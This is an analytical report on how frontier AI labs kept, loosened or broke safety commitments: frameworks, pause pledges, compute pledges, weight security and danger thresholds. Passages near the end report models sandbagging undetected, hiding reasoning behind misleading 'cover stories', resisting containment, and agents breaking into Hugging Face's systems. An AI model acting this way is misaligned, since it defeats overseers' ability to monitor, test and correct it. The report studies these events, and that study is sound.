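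Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before they signed, so they had already kept this part of the promise. Of the other thirteen companies, seven (54%) kept it, counting xAI, which had published only a draft. Without xAI, the figure is six out of thirteen (46%).

The largest developers published frameworks at a much higher rate. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum did so, compared with four of the other ten original signatories. A leading lab that used the overall rate of 63% to estimate its own chances of keeping a promise of this kind would probably be too pessimistic.

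The deadline seems to have prompted action. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks in November 2025 and noted that more than half had announced theirs that year. Most of the frameworks announced that year appeared in February, around the time of the summit.

Most companies that missed the deadline did not produce a framework afterward. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) found that eight of the twenty signatories still had none, including all three Chinese companies. METR's list had shown the same number without a full framework more than a year earlier. If these companies had only underestimated the work, several should have finished by then. A framework is a few dozen pages at most, so it's hard to believe they couldn't write one. Some may have decided they no longer needed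 to. Inflection had turned to business software before the Seoul summit, and 01.AI, one of the later signatories, stopped training its own largest models in early 2025.

The companies had promised to publish a framework and had also agreed on what it should contain. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, judged that most of the sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of this promise, which would leave at most seven that fulfilled all of it.

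Vague wording in the frameworks makes any stricter count difficult. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. But they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

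### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, mostly from public sources, and sent the companies a survey, which five of them completed. Seven outside experts gave each company letter grades in up to six areas that matched their expertise. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

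| Company | Overall grade | Change since the previous edition | Grade for safety framework | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | None | B- | Published |
| OpenAI | C | Down from C+ | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | None | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ | Up from D | C- | Published |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | Down from D | D- | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | None | D- | Did not sign |
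| xAI | F | Down from D | D | Published |
| DeepSeek | F | Down from D | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | New to the index | F | Not published |

These grades cover safety practice in general, so a company can keep every promise it makes and still score badly. DeepSeek, for example, could not break the Seoul commitments because it never signed them. A more relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

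The institute recommends that Anthropic restore its pause commitment and that Google DeepMind reverse its own retreat and make clear who can halt a release. It wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the company's Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of a new model before staff use it widely. In one case, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute also recommends that xAI tie its danger thresholds to specific safeguards. It wants the companies without frameworks to publish them, and several of the others to make their thresholds measurable.

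Measurable thresholds would make promises easier to check. But if a lab restored its pause pledge, competition would still give it the same reasons to abandon it. The lab could have little confidence of keeping the pledge unless something else changed, such as the law or its rivals' behaviour.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and must assume that official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which releases its models' weights, told Axios that the index penalises companies that do so because their customers can add their own safety controls. That may explain part of Mistral's poor grade, but not its failure to publish the framework it promised in Seoul.

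In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), reviewers had already described a persistent gap between companies' written frameworks and their actions. The summer edition, still the latest on the institute's website on December 2, 2026, doesn't cover the September pledges or the delays and pauses in the second half of the year.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks

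Labs have seldom broken a pledge to pause outright. They have usually changed the pledge before a model put it to the test.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower. The second version, from April 2025, was looser in several ways. OpenAI dropped persuasion, which it said it would handle through its usage policies and the rules it sets for its models' behaviour. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, and added its escape clause.

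The reviewers had counted OpenAI among the labs that had weakened their pledges. But OpenAI kept its commitment to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has adequate safeguards, and it acted on that commitment with Astra in August 2026, a month after the review.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model neared a danger threshold before the right protections were ready, it would pause deployment or development or take other steps to stay safe. In February 2025, it revised this to say only that it might pause, and added its own escape clause, arguing that some protections do little good unless the whole field adopts them. The institute's reviewers concluded that the company had in effect voided its earlier commitments to pause.

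In other respects, Google DeepMind's framework has grown stricter. Later versions cover manipulation, misaligned models and risks from models used only internally. The company also raised the security level it recommends for models that could speed up AI research. Meta expanded its framework too. The April 2026 version covers loss of control and describes threat scenarios in more detail, but the reviewers found that Meta had also weakened its commitment to pausing. All three companies now promise to examine more kinds of danger but make weaker promises to stop when they find one.

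Frequent revisions make it hard to judge whether a lab has kept its promises. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, or about one every four months. Many of the changes were small, but when a policy is revised this often, a promise due in a year will probably come due under a different version.

### Promises that slipped

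In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its secured computing power over four years and set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to carry out the pledge. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team had never received close to 20%.

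Sam Altman restated the pledge that August, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This version is broader, because it covers any safety work, such as stopping users from misusing ChatGPT. It may also be larger, since the original pledge was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI now has ten times as much, that fifth is only 2% of its current total.

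OpenAI technically has until July 2027 to keep its original promise. It never said how it would spread the computing power over the four years, so it could give almost nothing at first and catch up later. But without published figures, outsiders can't tell whether it is on track. The most likely reason for the early shortfall is that OpenAI wanted the chips for other things. It had already secured them when it made the pledge, so it could have supplied them.

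When xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, it promised a revised version within three months, by May 10. TechCrunch reported that the company missed the deadline without acknowledging it on its official channels. xAI published the final version on August 20, 102 days late. Other companies had written frameworks that were at least as detailed, so xAI could presumably have finished on time if it had made the work a priority.

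Google and OpenAI have both published safety information weeks after a model's first release. Signatories of the White House commitments had agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases" within the commitments' scope. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025 and published its model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, 22 days later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. General release came in June, so the card was two months early by that standard. In August, 60 British politicians still accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

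OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2, 2025. OpenAI published the tool's safety report 23 days later, when it extended access from its most expensive subscription to cheaper ones. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. That is a reasonable reading of the White House commitments, which apply only to models more powerful than those already available.

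Neither company said that it had failed to finish its safety tests in time. Each relied on a narrow meaning of a word such as "release" or "frontier". Either could have avoided the argument by promising a report before the public first uses a model, or within 30 days afterward. Both late reports would have met the 30-day limit.

### Promises kept

Labs' successes attract less attention. When Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks by the Seoul deadline, few people outside the field noticed.

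In 2024, OpenAI kept a promise with a short deadline. On May 28, it gave a new board committee 90 days to review its safety practices and said it would then publish the recommendations it adopted. The 90 days ended on August 26. OpenAI published the results on September 16, which was not late because it had set no date for publication.

When the G7 countries launched a reporting scheme for AI developers in February 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI pledged to take part in the first round. The Future of Life Institute records that all three submitted substantive reports. The Frontier Model Forum also set up an agreement for its members to warn each other about threats and weaknesses, and announced in February 2026 that they had used it. It did not say which companies had shared information or what the information was about.

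Google DeepMind promises in its current framework to review it at least once a year. The company has so far published a new version every seven to nine months, although one of those revisions loosened its pause commitment.

Anthropic kept an if-then commitment when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and has finished several of its Roadmap goals, some early.

### Promises not yet due

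Anthropic and OpenAI together made one of the most recent promises with a deadline. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on December 5, 2026, the companies disclosed that each had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption that internet security depends on. In their joint statement, both said that in the first half of 2027 they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

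They have good reason to keep this promise. Each would be protecting its own secrets, neither would put itself at a disadvantage to the other by acting, and the US government is urging others to do the same. They are also unlikely to decide that the switch was a mistake. The main risk is that they will be unable to finish, since a large company has to find every place where it uses the old encryption and may have to wait for its suppliers. "Finish" is also open to interpretation, and a company that had converted its main services but not some old internal tools might well say it was done.

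Anthropic's remaining Roadmap goals fall due between December 15, 2026 and July 1, 2027, and OpenAI's four-year computing pledge also ends in July 2027. Other promises have no date, so a grader has no obvious point at which to call them broken. In its April 2026 framework, Meta committed to publishing a specification of how it intends its most advanced models to behave, but it had not done so by early June. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework.

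### Which promises fail, and why

Labs don't always explain themselves, so the causes in this table are partly a matter of judgment.

| Promise | Type | Outcome | Likely cause of any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen companies: framework by February 2025 | Document with a date | Ten published, one of them a draft | Mostly unwilling; some may have thought it unnecessary |
| xAI: final framework by May 2025 | Document with a date | 102 days late | Probably unwilling to make it a priority |
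| OpenAI: 90-day safety review | Document with a date | Kept | |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI: G7 reports | Document with a date | Kept | |
| Google and OpenAI: safety reports for new models | Standing practice | Two about three weeks after first release | Unwilling to delay the release; disputed wording |
| OpenAI: 20% of its computing power | Resources | Reported shortfall, then a broader pledge; open until July 2027 | Unwilling |
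| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards for a dangerous model | If-then | Kept | |
| OpenAI: stricter controls on Astra | If-then | Kept | |
| Four labs: pause if risks become too high | If-then | Loosened before any lab had to pause under it | Judged unwise, and probably unwilling |
| Sixteen companies: protect model weights | Security | Little public evidence | Unable, unwilling or merely silent |

Few of these failures happened because a lab was unable to do what it promised. Most of those in the table involve documents that a company could have written or chips that it already had. Inability matters more for difficult technical work, such as Anthropic's safety buffers and the strictest levels of security. A lab that asks only whether it can finish the work in time will overlook the most common cause of failure, so it should also ask what else will compete for the same people and money when the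 promise is due.

Leading labs have most reliably kept promises to publish a document by a fixed date. Keeping such a promise takes a few people a few months and doesn't delay a product, and it's easy to check whether the company has done it. Smaller companies have a much worse record. Promises to publish something with every release are harder to keep, because the work comes due just when the lab is in a hurry to launch. OpenAI's computing pledge is the only precise promise of resources here, so it is weak evidence of how well labs keep such promises in general.

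Anthropic and OpenAI kept if-then commitments to add safeguards when a model required them, because they could add them within weeks or had prepared them in advance. If-then commitments to stop for as long as necessary have not lasted. Anthropic greatly widened its escape clause after 13 months, OpenAI added one after 16, and Google DeepMind loosened its pledge after nine. Meta published its revised framework 14 months after its first. A lab that makes an open-ended promise to pause should expect pressure to rewrite it within about a year and a half, perhaps before any model reaches the threshold.

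These counts don't give a reliable overall rate. The Seoul count is the fairest sample because it includes every company that signed. But even if its sixteen promises were a random selection from all dated promises, a result of ten out of sixteen would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 85%. The promises also all concerned the same document and deadline.

The individual cases are even less representative, because journalists are more likely to cover a missed deadline than a report published on time. If labs kept 80 of 100 promises, and journalists covered 90% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, the public record would contain 18 failures and eight successes. Labs would appear to keep 31% of their promises.

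Other biases make labs look better than they are. A lab may announce a promise only when the work is nearly done, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in effect did in Seoul. Graders rarely count a promise as broken if it was vague or if the lab withdrew it in time. For example, if a grader leaves out the four pause pledges because they never fell due, the if-then commitments in the table have a record of two kept out of two. If the grader counts all four as failures, the record is two out of six.

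## What labs expected internally when they made their promises

Labs almost never publish the odds they gave themselves of keeping a promise. When a lab breaks one, the public record looks the same whether the lab had put those odds at 90% and was unlucky, or had put them at 5% and misled everyone who relied on the promise.

Outsiders can still learn something about what labs expected from what people wrote at the time, what others predicted and what insiders remember now. Memories are the weakest evidence, because people who know how something turned out tend to believe they expected it. Those who have described Anthropic's early expectations also have a stake in appearing honest or right.

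### Security against governments

The best-documented case is the protection against state-backed hackers that many people thought Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy required for its most capable models.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic wrote that complying with higher safety levels might take "research or technical breakthroughs". It expected even the ASL-3 measures to be "difficult, binding constraints", and warned that its ideas about the levels above ASL-3 were highly speculative.

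Outside estimates of the difficulty soon followed. RAND defined five levels of security. Level 4 stops most attacks by moderately capable states, and Level 5 stops the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. In February 2024 Jeffrey Ladish, who had left Anthropic's security team two years earlier, gave a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024). He guessed that most labs were between Level 2 and Level 3, and thought commercial incentives might get some to Level 4 but probably not to Level 5. He cited RAND's suggestion that the research needed for Level 5 might take as long as five years, until early 2029, and guessed that it would cost an AI company about a third of its budget. Even governments struggle with this. Chinese hackers stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into the less secure companies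 working on it.

Anthropic kept the requirement after these warnings. In October 2024 it wrote that it expected models that could automate AI research to need protection from "state-level adversaries". In May 2025 it made this protection the minimum for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It also wrote that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

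That sentence is hard to reconcile with what people at the company now say. Karnofsky writes that he began pushing to replace the policy in February 2025, three months before that version came out. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had recognised that some of the later safeguards would "likely be difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. The two statements are compatible if "achievable" meant achievable with a government's help, but few readers in 2025 would have guessed that. The sentence also gave no date, so it would be true even if the safeguards became achievable only years after they were needed.

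How far the promise exceeded what was feasible also depends on the ASL-4 standard, which Anthropic never finished. RAND judged only its top level, Level 5, to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written an ASL-4 standard closer to Level 4, which would have been hard to meet but perhaps possible.

### What Karnofsky and Habryka remember

Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not build security strong enough to keep out state attackers in time without a pause or something close to it, a view that dates from February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he adds that the company's leaders saw "a reasonable probability" of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years.

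Together these beliefs imply a rough confidence level. Suppose "a reasonable probability" meant 40%, and there was a 10% chance that Anthropic would pause if it reached the threshold without the security. Its chance of keeping the promise for the two years was then 60% plus 10% of 40%, or 64%. Most of that comes from the chance that the models would improve slowly, since Anthropic would have a 90% chance of breaking the promise if they did cross the threshold.

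Karnofsky has since recalled that in 2023 he already thought state-proof security was out of reach if powerful AI came very soon. He supported the target anyway because he assumed that companies knew better than he did what they could achieve and would push back on anything they couldn't. He also thought that some things that seemed impossible might not be, and that it was useful to agree on the target and "figure something out" later. He did not expect people to treat the policy as a set of hard promises that Anthropic would keep whatever its rivals did.

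Documents from the time support part of his account. METR's original proposal, which he helped develop, contained an escape clause, and his 2024 primer on if-then commitments suggested one too. The documents do not show how feasible he thought the security target was, so that part relies on his memory.

His assumption that companies would object to unrealistic targets suggests how a company can make a promise without anyone estimating the odds of keeping it. The outside designers leave the company to judge feasibility, while the company's staff may assume that the designers have asked only for what is reasonable.

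Some of the gap between what labs promised and what they expected emerged after they made the promises. Karnofsky says he now has a better sense of how difficult it is to protect model weights from the strongest attackers. He also points out that Anthropic adopted the policy when the prospects for strict AI regulation were near their peak. Anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected labs to get far more government help by 2026 than they did.

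Habryka remembers more confidence inside Anthropic. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, he writes that employees told him they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it. He told them that this level of security was unachievable and that people should assume Anthropic would change the ASL-4 standard before having to meet it. He says nearly every employee he spoke to dismissed this. Some told him to defer to Jason Clinton, the company's head of security, because Clinton thought the work was on track. This is second-hand evidence of Clinton's view, and Habryka was recalling it after events had matched his prediction.

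Habryka, who describes his security background as amateur, argued that attackers have had the advantage for decades and that practically no large computing project has kept determined states out. He says he made the prediction both online and in person, and he named another researcher who he thought could confirm it. Anthropic did replace the standard before it had to meet it. That supports his prediction of what the company would do more strongly than it supports his reason, since Anthropic also blamed its rivals' behaviour and the political climate.

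Another exchange in the same discussion suggests how both sides could have been sincere. One commenter pointed out that the US government already trusts Claude with classified information, so some copies of the model must be well protected. Another replied that Anthropic also keeps the weights in many internet-connected data centres, and could stop only by closing its consumer product and losing nearly all its income. An engineer could therefore honestly say that security against state attackers was possible, even if anyone who looked at the company's revenue could say that Anthropic would never adopt it.

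### What outsiders predicted

Early in 2025, about a year before Anthropic dropped its implied pledge to pause, one safety researcher made a detailed forecast about "high-assurance safety cases", which are thorough, auditable arguments that a lab is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. The researcher set the bar at a risk of about 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If AI that outperforms top human experts arrived within four years, the researcher estimated, a lab would have less than a 20% chance of making such a case.

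The forecast relied partly on the difficulty of Level 5 security. The other main obstacle was "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Even with unusually favorable evidence, the researcher expected about a 3% chance of scheming to remain. The lab would still have to cut the risk twelvefold, such as with controls to stop a scheming model from doing harm.

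The researcher also predicted that no lab would pause alone if it lacked a safety case. The researcher expected a relatively careful lab to conclude that it could do more good by staying in the race, which is close to the argument Anthropic made in 2026. A lab that meant to pause could have published a clear policy and asked its employees to hold it to that policy. No lab had done so, which the researcher took as some evidence that none would pause.

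Habryka also set up a prediction market on the first version of Anthropic's policy, after an argument with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who thought there was a reasonable chance that the company's security commitments would lead it to pause. The question, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them to pause …?*, was about a delay of at least a month. Traders using play money gave it a 21% chance in February 2025 and an 11% chance that October. Between those dates, Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place, which removed the most obvious reason for a pause.

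Traders could have set a low price even if they expected Anthropic to keep its word. The chance of a pause is the chance that security is late multiplied by the chance that Anthropic pauses if it is. Traders could have reached 11% by thinking that security was 11% likely to be late and that Anthropic would certainly pause if so, which puts the chance of a broken promise at zero. They could also have thought that security was 55% likely to be late and that Anthropic would then be only 20% likely to pause, which puts the chance of a broken promise at 44%. A market on whether Anthropic would pause if its security were late would have been more useful.

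The market was also small, with only a few thousand units of play money traded, and it concerned ASL-3 security, which was never meant to stop a determined state. One commenter thought a short, token pause fairly likely, but gave only about a 5% chance to a pause long enough to solve the problems as confidently as the danger required.

### Dates for capabilities and releases

A promise tied to a capability can fail because the capability arrives early, so the odds of keeping it depend on the lab's forecasts of its own progress. Labs often publish these forecasts as dates without probabilities. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, for example, Anthropic calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams.

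"As soon as" marks early 2027 as the early end of a range, not as Anthropic's best estimate. If Anthropic had thought the systems had an even chance of arriving by then, it would also have seen a substantial chance of an earlier arrival and could have named an earlier date. Anthropic doesn't say what probability it means by "plausible," and the number makes a large difference. The table below counts twelve months from the Roadmap's publication in February 2026 and uses the same lognormal spread as the earlier examples.

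| Chance of arrival by early 2027 | Median date | Date by which arrival is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | January 2028 | September 2029 |
| 20% | August 2027 | January 2029 |
| 50% | February 2027 | January 2028 |

It is right to plan safeguards around an early date, such as one by which an event has a 10% chance of happening. But readers who mistake that date for the median will think Anthropic forecast badly if it passes without the event, even though that should happen nine times in ten.

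In this case, progress seems to have come sooner, since Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold. That threshold differs slightly from what the Roadmap describes, and the company was counting models it had not yet built. If the two are close, though, the capability arrived before early 2027, the early end of Anthropic's range. That would be surprising if early 2027 was the 10% date, but not if it was the median. A lab whose early dates keep turning out too late should set earlier ones and bring forward the safeguards that depend on them.

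OpenAI's best-known dates are goals. It aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and said that month that it had succeeded. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When Sam Altman announced the goals, he warned that OpenAI might fail completely, but he gave no odds. Success with the intern is weak evidence of what odds OpenAI had in mind, because a lab is only 1.8 times as likely to meet a date it has a 90% chance of meeting as one it has a 50% chance of meeting. OpenAI also decided for itself what counted as an intern.

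The March 2028 date could mislead anyone planning safeguards around it. If it is OpenAI's median, there is an even chance that the automated researcher arrives sooner, in which case a safeguard due that month would come too late. With the same spread as before, counting from September 2026, there is a one-in-ten chance that the automated researcher arrives by about the middle of 2027.

Release dates have a similar problem, because labs usually plan launches assuming that safety tests will not delay them. If engineers have a 50% chance of finishing a model by a certain date, and there is a separate 20% chance that the tests delay it, the chance of releasing it on time is only 40%. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026, Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's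 written framework supports his claim, but the company had not told anyone how likely it thought such a delay was.

The same article reported Anthropic's August statement that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model and paused general releases of new ones. This did not break a promise, because the August statement was conditional and concerned different models, but it does show that a lab's confidence about its current models is a poor guide to the next ones.

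### What staff have said

Some employees say their leaders are more worried than they sound in public. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Another Anthropic researcher, Sam Marks, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

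These statements are about danger and came three years after the first Responsible Scaling Policy, so they are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thought it was in 2023 that it would keep its promises. They matter more for recent promises, because a leader who privately thinks that nobody knows how to align a powerful model should have low confidence in any promise to keep its risks acceptable. But the difference between private and public statements may not have lasted long. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet.

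The broadest account of private opinion, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), came out on November 24 and drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

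To catch dangerous behaviour, labs have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story". A lab that promised to catch dangerous behaviour this way should now be less confident that it can.

People who are alarmed are more likely to talk to a reporter, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had already reported concern among researchers in August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The companies did not deny the concern in November. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

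None of this is as informative as a memo written before a company made a promise, estimating how likely it was to keep the promise. Courts can force companies to disclose such memos if they exist.

### Why the promises and the estimates came apart

Overconfidence explains part of the gap. If Habryka's memory is accurate, many employees thought Anthropic could meet a target that outside security specialists considered years away, and in 2025 the company still called its safeguards achievable. But if Karnofsky already doubted the target, overconfidence does not explain why Anthropic set it.

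People inside Anthropic seem to have disagreed about what the company had promised, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate bluff in which nobody expected the promises to bind. Karnofsky says that getting one lab to pause alone was never a main aim. Hubinger had once defended the policy by saying that it made clear when Anthropic would pause, but in 2026 he explained that he had been describing what the text required, not saying that Anthropic would never change it. Yet in 2023 he had also thought that the security commitments might well cause a pause, and other employees told Habryka that they were prepared for one.

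The best-supported explanation is that Anthropic chose its targets without much regard to whether it could meet them. Karnofsky says so directly. The results also fit, because the same method produced ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could put in place at reasonable cost and an ASL-4 target that it thought might be impossible. If Anthropic had checked each target for feasibility, it would probably have noticed the difference sooner. This explanation does not fit OpenAI's computing pledge, which was feasible because OpenAI already had the chips.

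Even for Anthropic, the explanation fits 2023 better than 2025. By February 2025 Karnofsky was pushing to replace the policy, but the public text stayed in force for another year. He says the process was long and difficult, and he wishes it had been much faster. Anthropic had set a target without estimating its odds of meeting it. During that year, the target became a promise that some insiders did not expect the company to keep, and outsiders had no way of knowing this.

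Before a lab publishes a promise, it could ask several employees, including some who will have to do the work, to write down separately how likely the lab is to keep it. The lab could give the sealed estimates to its outside evaluators, repeat the exercise every six months, and publish all the numbers when the promise falls due. If the estimates fell from 80% to 20%, the evaluators could ask why the lab had not changed the public text.

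## How much room for error danger thresholds should leave

To keep an if-then commitment, a lab has to notice when its condition is met. It can't directly measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so it relies on indirect signs and has to decide how strong they must be before it acts. A cautious lab acts on weaker signs, even though some models will then get safeguards they never needed.

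### How a lab tests for a threshold

OpenAI sets out its procedure in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The company begins with automated tests of skills related to the dangerous one. For biological weapons, these include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score, called an "indicative threshold", that would suggest the model may have crossed the danger threshold. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.

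The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. Senior management then accepts or rejects the group's advice.

The tests can miss an ability that the model has. Attackers may later find better prompts or tools than the testers had, so OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could sandbag without being detected.

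Models also improve between tests. Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic repeated its full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines raw computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, or after six months of smaller improvements, such as fine-tuning, had built up. In its current policy, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months. If AI doubled the pace of progress, so that one year brought 81-fold growth, the same increase would take 3.8 months.

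Even a correct warning can come too late for a lab to build its safeguards. Suppose the warning comes when a model is a sixfold increase in computing power away from danger, the margin in Anthropic's first policy. If computing power grows ninefold a year, the lab has 9.8 months. If its best estimate for finishing the safeguard is six months, with the same spread as in the earlier examples, it has about an 84% chance of being ready. With 81-fold growth a year, it has 4.9 months and about a 34% chance. A fixed margin of computing power therefore gives the lab less time as progress speeds up.

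### The margins labs use

One kind of margin is an early-warning score. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind planned tests with an "alert threshold" to flag models that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. Anthropic used easier tasks as a checkpoint. If a model could not complete a wide range of software jobs that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would assume it could not automate AI research either.

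OpenAI uses its lower threshold, High, as an early warning for its higher one, Critical. A model is High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if, for instance, it lets OpenAI improve its models by a generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI says it needs to have made significant progress on the safeguards for Critical by the time a model is High. It also begins work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

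Anthropic has moved away from fixed margins. In October 2024 it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve the tests. It dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision, saying that the science was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The current policy sets no fixed interval for capability tests. Instead, Anthropic must publish regular Risk Reports, and a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

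Both reasons for the 2024 changes are sensible, but not knowing how large a buffer should be is hardly a reason to have none. A lab that doesn't know whether it needs a fourfold or a tenfold buffer could use tenfold until it learns more.

Another kind of margin shifts the burden of proof. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to show that a model was well short of a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. This rule doesn't require an estimate of how fast models improve, and it led to the best-known cases of a lab acting early.

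### Acting without proof

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping with weapons was low. By February 2026, according to Anthropic, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, but those tests alone did not show that the risk was high, and the company still had no compelling evidence that it was. A lab that waited for such evidence would have gone more than nine months without the safeguards. If the model was harmless, the filters burdened Anthropic and its customers for no benefit.

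OpenAI reached the same point in biology soon afterwards. A model meets its High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In June 2025, as its models approached that level, OpenAI described the extra safeguards and outside testing it was preparing. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High, although it said in the accompanying safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

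OpenAI first treated a model as having High hacking capability in February 2026. Six months later, on August 6, it concluded after a few days of tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it restricted work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing work on its own model because of such concerns.

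OpenAI did pause training that summer, but before it rated Astra Critical. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company's largest planned run was still on hold, and gave both the break-in and early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. That run restarted on August 28, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

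By then the evidence was much stronger. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks that exploit known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

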